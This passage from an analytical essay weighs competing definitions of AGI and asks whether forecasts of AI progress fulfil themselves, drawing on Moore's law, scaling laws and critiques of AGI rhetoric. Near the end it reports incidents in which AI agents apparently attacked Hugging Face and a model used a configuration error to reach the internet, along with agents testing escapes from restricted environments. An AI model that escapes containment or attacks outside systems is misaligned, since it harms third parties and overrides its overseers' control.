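ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system that "can learn like a human". In the spring of 2026, the foundation offered the gap between people and models on its games as proof that AGI didn't exist. When Astra later closed most of that gap, the foundation still declined to call it AGI. This is consistent with a more general criterion Chollet gave in 2024, that AGI would be here when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh expects Astra to struggle with trivial things an eight-year-old can do, which would mean it fails Chollet's criterion.

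Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to BusinessToday's article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He offered his own test, a list of ten tasks from a bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, and said that Astra could do only one or two. AGI Society notes that Marcus and Brundage would regard completing eight as strong evidence of generality. The test is admirably specific, but some of the tasks are very demanding, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which hardly any educated adult can do. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that Marcus had helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues before turning to his own list.

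| Verdict | Definition used | What would refute the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues: GPT-4 is an early, incomplete AGI | broad reasoning, planning and learning | its answers to new problems turn out to be memorised |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: AGI existed by 2023 | a wide range of topics and tasks, at any level | LLMs can do only the tasks developers trained them for |
| Chen and colleagues: LLMs have general intelligence | breadth and depth like a person's | performance collapses on new problems across a broad area of ordinary thought |
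| Brockman: AGI is probably here | learns from and adapts to its user | Astra doesn't improve with a user's feedback over weeks of work |
| Huang, March: AGI is here | can build a billion-dollar company | AI systems given a fair chance repeatedly fail to do so |
| Huang, September: AGI is here | none | nothing |
| ARC Prize: AGI is not here | learns like a human | nobody can find tasks that people learn easily and AI doesn't |
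| Marcus: AGI is not here | about eight of ten demanding tasks | one system does eight |

### The same measurements, opposite verdicts

People can accept every test result for Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Its memory is one example. Everyone agrees that Astra can keep notes and that its parameters don't change while it works. Brockman told Stratechery that it's a detail whether memory is in the parameters or in a scratchpad, and he was impressed by how far note-taking had brought AI agents. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of counting such substitutes as long-term memory. An experiment that measured whether the notes let Astra improve at a job as a new employee does could at least narrow the disagreement, but another experiment on how Astra stores them wouldn't resolve it.

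Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Someone who defines AGI as matching a capable person could take the first point as a sign of success. Goertzel wants a machine that also creates something new, so he sees Astra as a tool.

Nobody can therefore judge the trajectory claim without first specifying a definition of AGI. If AGI means broad ability at any level, it has already arrived. If it means reaching the human median in each of ten areas, forecasters have to track each area separately. If it means learning a job over months as people do, nobody yet has a trend from which to forecast it.

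## Whether talk of a trajectory describes the future or helps to make it

A forecast about AI, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can change the outcome it predicts, because investors, engineers and officials read it and act on it. Some critics conclude that people who talk about a trajectory towards AGI are helping to create one.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists studied this effect in other technologies long before the current AI boom. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Researchers promise a result to win funding. Once a funder accepts the promise, the researchers have to deliver and the funder has to defend the spending. Rivals who doubt the promise may pursue the same result anyway because they fear being left behind if it comes true.

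One of his examples is the worldwide race for high-definition television. In 1986 Japan proposed its own system as the world standard. European governments and manufacturers responded with a rival, HD-MAC, but gave it up in 1993, after American engineers had shown that a fully digital system would work. Viewers eventually got high-definition television through other systems.

In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) point out that expectations matter most before a technology has proved useful, when developers still have to keep attracting investment. The study of expectations was an established field by 2006, when Borup, Brown and colleagues introduced a journal issue on it with *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

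Promises of AGI help companies attract staff as well as money. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) reports a senior AI executive's remark that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the executive said, companies couldn't recruit from Jane Street, a high-paying trading firm, and if it were almost here, there would be no point in joining.

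Expectations can bring AI research more money and more people, but they can't make a method work. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a false rumour and all withdraw their money. Belief alone can ruin a bank because its survival depends on what depositors do, whereas a machine's abilities don't depend on what anyone thinks of them.

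### Moore's law as a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had roughly doubled every year. He projected the trend ten years ahead, from about 64 components to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

The industry later turned this observation into a schedule. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software, mostly from different companies, and a factory can't use a machine that arrives on time if the chemicals for it are two years late. As Sarma and colleagues describe, the Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as the baseline for its 1994 roadmap so that companies, investors and governments could plan together. Later editions marked steps that nobody yet knew how to solve in red, so researchers could see where to work.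 Companies also tried to beat the schedule. Chips with 180-nanometre features were due in 2001 according to the 1994 edition, but manufacturers were making them in 1999.

Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the predicted pace. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls Moore's law by far the most successful example of managing people's expectations in innovation.

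But the expectation could not sustain the trend indefinitely, even though the industry still wanted the doublings. From about 2005, engineers could no longer make smaller transistors run much faster without overheating. The cost of a leading factory rose past $10 billion, and most companies stopped trying to make the most advanced chips. The industry issued the last edition of its international roadmap in 2016.

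### Are scaling laws self-fulfilling?

Moore's law gives a yearly rate of progress, whereas a scaling law contains no dates. Hoffmann's formula predicts the same loss for a given model whether a company trains it this year or in ten years. The loss is also the same whether or not the developers believe the formula.

Expectations influence progress through engineering and spending. When a large training run's loss is higher than predicted, engineers look for a mistake and fix it, so they use the prediction partly as a target. Predictions also make large purchases easier to justify. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a thousandth of the computing power, so it knew roughly what loss its money would buy.

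The closest equivalent of Moore's law is therefore the fivefold annual growth in training compute. It continues because companies expect larger models to repay their cost and expect rivals to build them. Chipmakers and electricity companies plan around the same expectation, which helps make the growth possible. The trend is real but fragile, since a loss of confidence could end it without any technical failure. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so many of them could be wrong in the same direction.

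AI companies have no common roadmap, but some set their own target dates. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders can check how many transistors are on a chip, but OpenAI decides what counts as an automated researcher, so it could meet its target partly by choosing an easy definition.

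The argument's fourth premise is that continued progress will supply every ability AGI requires, and this is the premise that belief can do the least to make true. Money might help researchers find a way to give models lasting memory, but decades of promises and funding may not be enough, as with fusion power.

### AGI as a term that serves its sellers

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who helped devise the octopus argument, make the political case against the term. They call AGI "a vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the financial interests of the organisations trying to build it. Their clearest example is the $100 billion profit test in the reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

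Hanna and Bender argue that belief in AGI makes it seem reasonable to hand important social work to programs that predict text, and that it gives powerful people an excuse to put off hard decisions. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that AI's carbon emissions needn't worry us because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI also helped to motivate the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025.

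Some of this evidence is good. At the launch of Stargate, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". But Stargate's backers announced it as a private investment, so it is a weak example of the public spending that worries Hanna and Bender. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state laws. Other examples, such as the California governor's plans to use AI against traffic and homelessness, don't involve AGI, since a politician can expect too much of a chatbot without believing that AGI is coming.

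The charge of convenient vagueness also doesn't fit every definition. A company looking for a flattering test would not have chosen the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-5 scored only 57 percent. The charge is much stronger against announcements that come with no definition, such as Jensen Huang's in September 2026. Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Heaven that companies can claim to be winning the race to AGI for as long as investors believe them, since nobody has agreed on what would count as reaching it.

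### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres look for the motive in ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism and extropianism, which want to use technology to overcome human limits
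- singularitarianism, which expects machines to start improving themselves at runaway speed
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading through space and merging with machines
- rationalism, here an online community interested in clear reasoning and the dangers of AI
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future

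They trace these values to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI and lead them to produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

Some of the historical links are real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But such links don't show what engineers believe today, or that their beliefs explain the harm their systems do, since a company can release a biased system out of haste rather than ideology.

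James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the acronym lumps together movements that contradict each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central figure in rationalism, wants an international ban on building superintelligence, whereas many extropians wanted technology to advance faster. Gebru and Torres can answer that both sides think AGI will decide humanity's fate, and that this belief attracts money and talent whichever side people take.

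Yudkowsky's career supports that answer. Heaven reports that Yudkowsky is credited with introducing DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first big backers. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had "got many of us interested" in it. The thesis is therefore fairly persuasive about how a few influential companies began. It explains much less about chipmakers, cloud providers or governments, which have ordinary commercial and military reasons to want powerful AI.

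Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which developers can write safety protocols. This advice doesn't depend on their history of the idea of AGI. A developer can specify how a translation program should behave and test whether it does, which is much harder for a system meant to do everything.

### What fiction contributed

Stories have influenced AI research from the beginning. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said we should expect thinking machines to take control eventually, and he cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel in which a people have destroyed their machines because they feared the machines would take over. Researchers also influenced fiction. Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*.

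The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its most influential form in the 1980s and 1990s. He used the term "Singularity" for the point at which machines surpass people and begin improving themselves, and Lawfare names this as an inspiration for Yudkowsky and other rationalists. A documented line of influence thus runs from a science fiction writer, through Yudkowsky, to the early funding of DeepMind and the interests of OpenAI's founders.

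Company leaders are open about fiction's influence on them. On the day in May 2024 when OpenAI presented a more natural voice for ChatGPT, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, discusses a novel by Iain M. Banks. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, Hedges interviews the historian Jill Lepore about her book. Lepore argues that science fiction and comic books shaped the early views of Silicon Valley's leaders, and she traces some of their ideas to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century.

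Fiction can mislead forecasters about how AGI would arrive. Katja Grace of AI Impacts told Heaven that "people imagine it as an event". A film needs a scene in which the computer wakes up, but a company may improve its models for years without any such moment. Fiction's influence on forecasters doesn't make AGI less likely, just as Szilard's reading of H. G. Wells didn't make a nuclear chain reaction less likely.

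Opponents have dismissed both promises and warnings about AGI as science fiction. Winfield compared AGI to faster-than-light travel, and Ng compared fears about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Shane Legg told Heaven that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe", and an AI that endangered humanity seemed even more fanciful. Amodei, who expects enormous benefits from AI, complained in his 2024 essay that people take such predictions less seriously when they come in a "sci-fi" tone. Critics who use the label can dismiss an idea without naming the step that won't work. The fact that people first met an idea in fiction isn't evidence about whether anyone can build it.

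### Is belief in AGI like a conspiracy theory?

Heaven argues that belief in AGI shares several features with conspiracy theories. The idea is flexible enough to survive failed predictions, believers feel they have seen a truth that others miss, and many hope for salvation from the world's problems. He says the comparison isn't perfect and that he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's often remarkable results.

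His main example is GPT-5, which disappointed many enthusiasts in the summer of 2025. They moved their dates for AGI later instead of doubting that it would come. But people should move their dates later when the evidence is disappointing. Kokotajlo did so that year, then moved his earlier again in 2026 when progress sped up, as someone who follows the evidence would. People who had decided after GPT-5 that LLMs were finished also needed to revise their views.

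Heaven also interviewed Jeremy Cohen, a scholar who studied a group in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. When a member died, the others decided that he must have done something wrong. People reason similarly when they blame every failure of a model on its harness, or when they decide, as soon as a model passes a test, that the test never measured intelligence. The comparison fits these habits better than it fits the trajectory claim, because forecasts of training compute or task length can turn out wrong within a year.

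The charge of secret knowledge is harder to dismiss. For example, Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment left outsiders to trust a conclusion they couldn't check. David Krueger, an AI researcher who thinks AGI may be about five years away, rejects the comparison and told Heaven that the real article of faith is the belief that AGI *won't* happen.

### Who benefits, and whether it matters

A claim can be true even if a company profits from making it. Suppose a company has a 90 percent chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't, because the announcement helps to raise money either way. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that AGI was near should raise their estimate only to about 53 percent after hearing the announcement. The company's interest makes the announcement almost useless as evidence, but gives no reason to go below 50 percent.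 A larger change would require measurements that the company didn't control.

Many believers also have no product to sell, or argue against their own short-term interests. Krueger thinks companies should stop at once. The 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for slower development. In September 2026, according to NDTV, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. That month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Amodei does have a stake, and an agreement to slow down could help a leading company keep its lead.

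Critics answer that a warning can also promote a product. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it might be misused, and the decision drew a lot of attention to a model that now looks weak. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

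The critics are right about the effect, but they need more evidence to show that companies issue warnings in order to sell. How much someone sacrifices by giving a warning is a useful clue to their motive. Signing a letter requires almost no sacrifice, while giving up equity or stopping a training run requires a large one. The incidents of 2026 are also difficult to explain as advertising. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

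Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun founded a company on the premise that LLMs are the wrong route to human-level AI, and Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to tell legislators that dangerous systems are far away, even if it tells investors something else.

### Forecasts that slow AI down

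Forecasts can intensify a race to build AGI. If two governments each believe that the first to build it will dominate the other, each will speed up and take the other's haste as confirmation. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, told Heaven that people who hear a development described as inevitable begin to doubt whether they could resist it. An essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* goes further and says that choices about "funding, attention and legitimacy" manufacture the inevitability. That argument is persuasive about the speed of development, but it can't be the whole explanation, because attention doesn't determine what a trained model can do.

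Forecasts can also lead people to slow down. In 2023, OpenAI wrote safety rules for dangerous abilities that its models didn't yet have but that it expected later ones might. Reuters reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the most serious level of cyber capability, and that it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

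In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because one had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. Reuters also relayed a report that the company had shelved that month's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

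These pauses were too short to break the trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 6 percent below where it would have been, while a one-year halt leaves it 80 percent below. By 22 November ARC Prize was already listing results for GPT-6.2. The immediate causes of the pauses were also mostly accidents, although companies that had not taken forecasts of dangerous AI seriously would have been less prepared to stop.

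Governments could impose a longer halt. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He also urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence was inevitable. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

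A forecaster who ignores such reactions can make a correct forecast wrong by publishing it. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by some date without a long pause and a 20 percent chance with one, and that alarming forecasts frighten governments, so that the chance of a pause equals the probability she publishes. If she publishes 60 percent, the true chance becomes 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20, or 36 percent. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 43 percent. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that pollsters could in principle find such a number for elections if they knew how voters would react, but nobody knows how governments will react to forecasts of AGI.

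Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the expected dates would change under different investment and diplomatic scenarios. In the example, publication changes the overall probability but not the 60 and 20 percent, so those are the figures a forecaster can defend. A government can also use them to see how much difference a pause would make.
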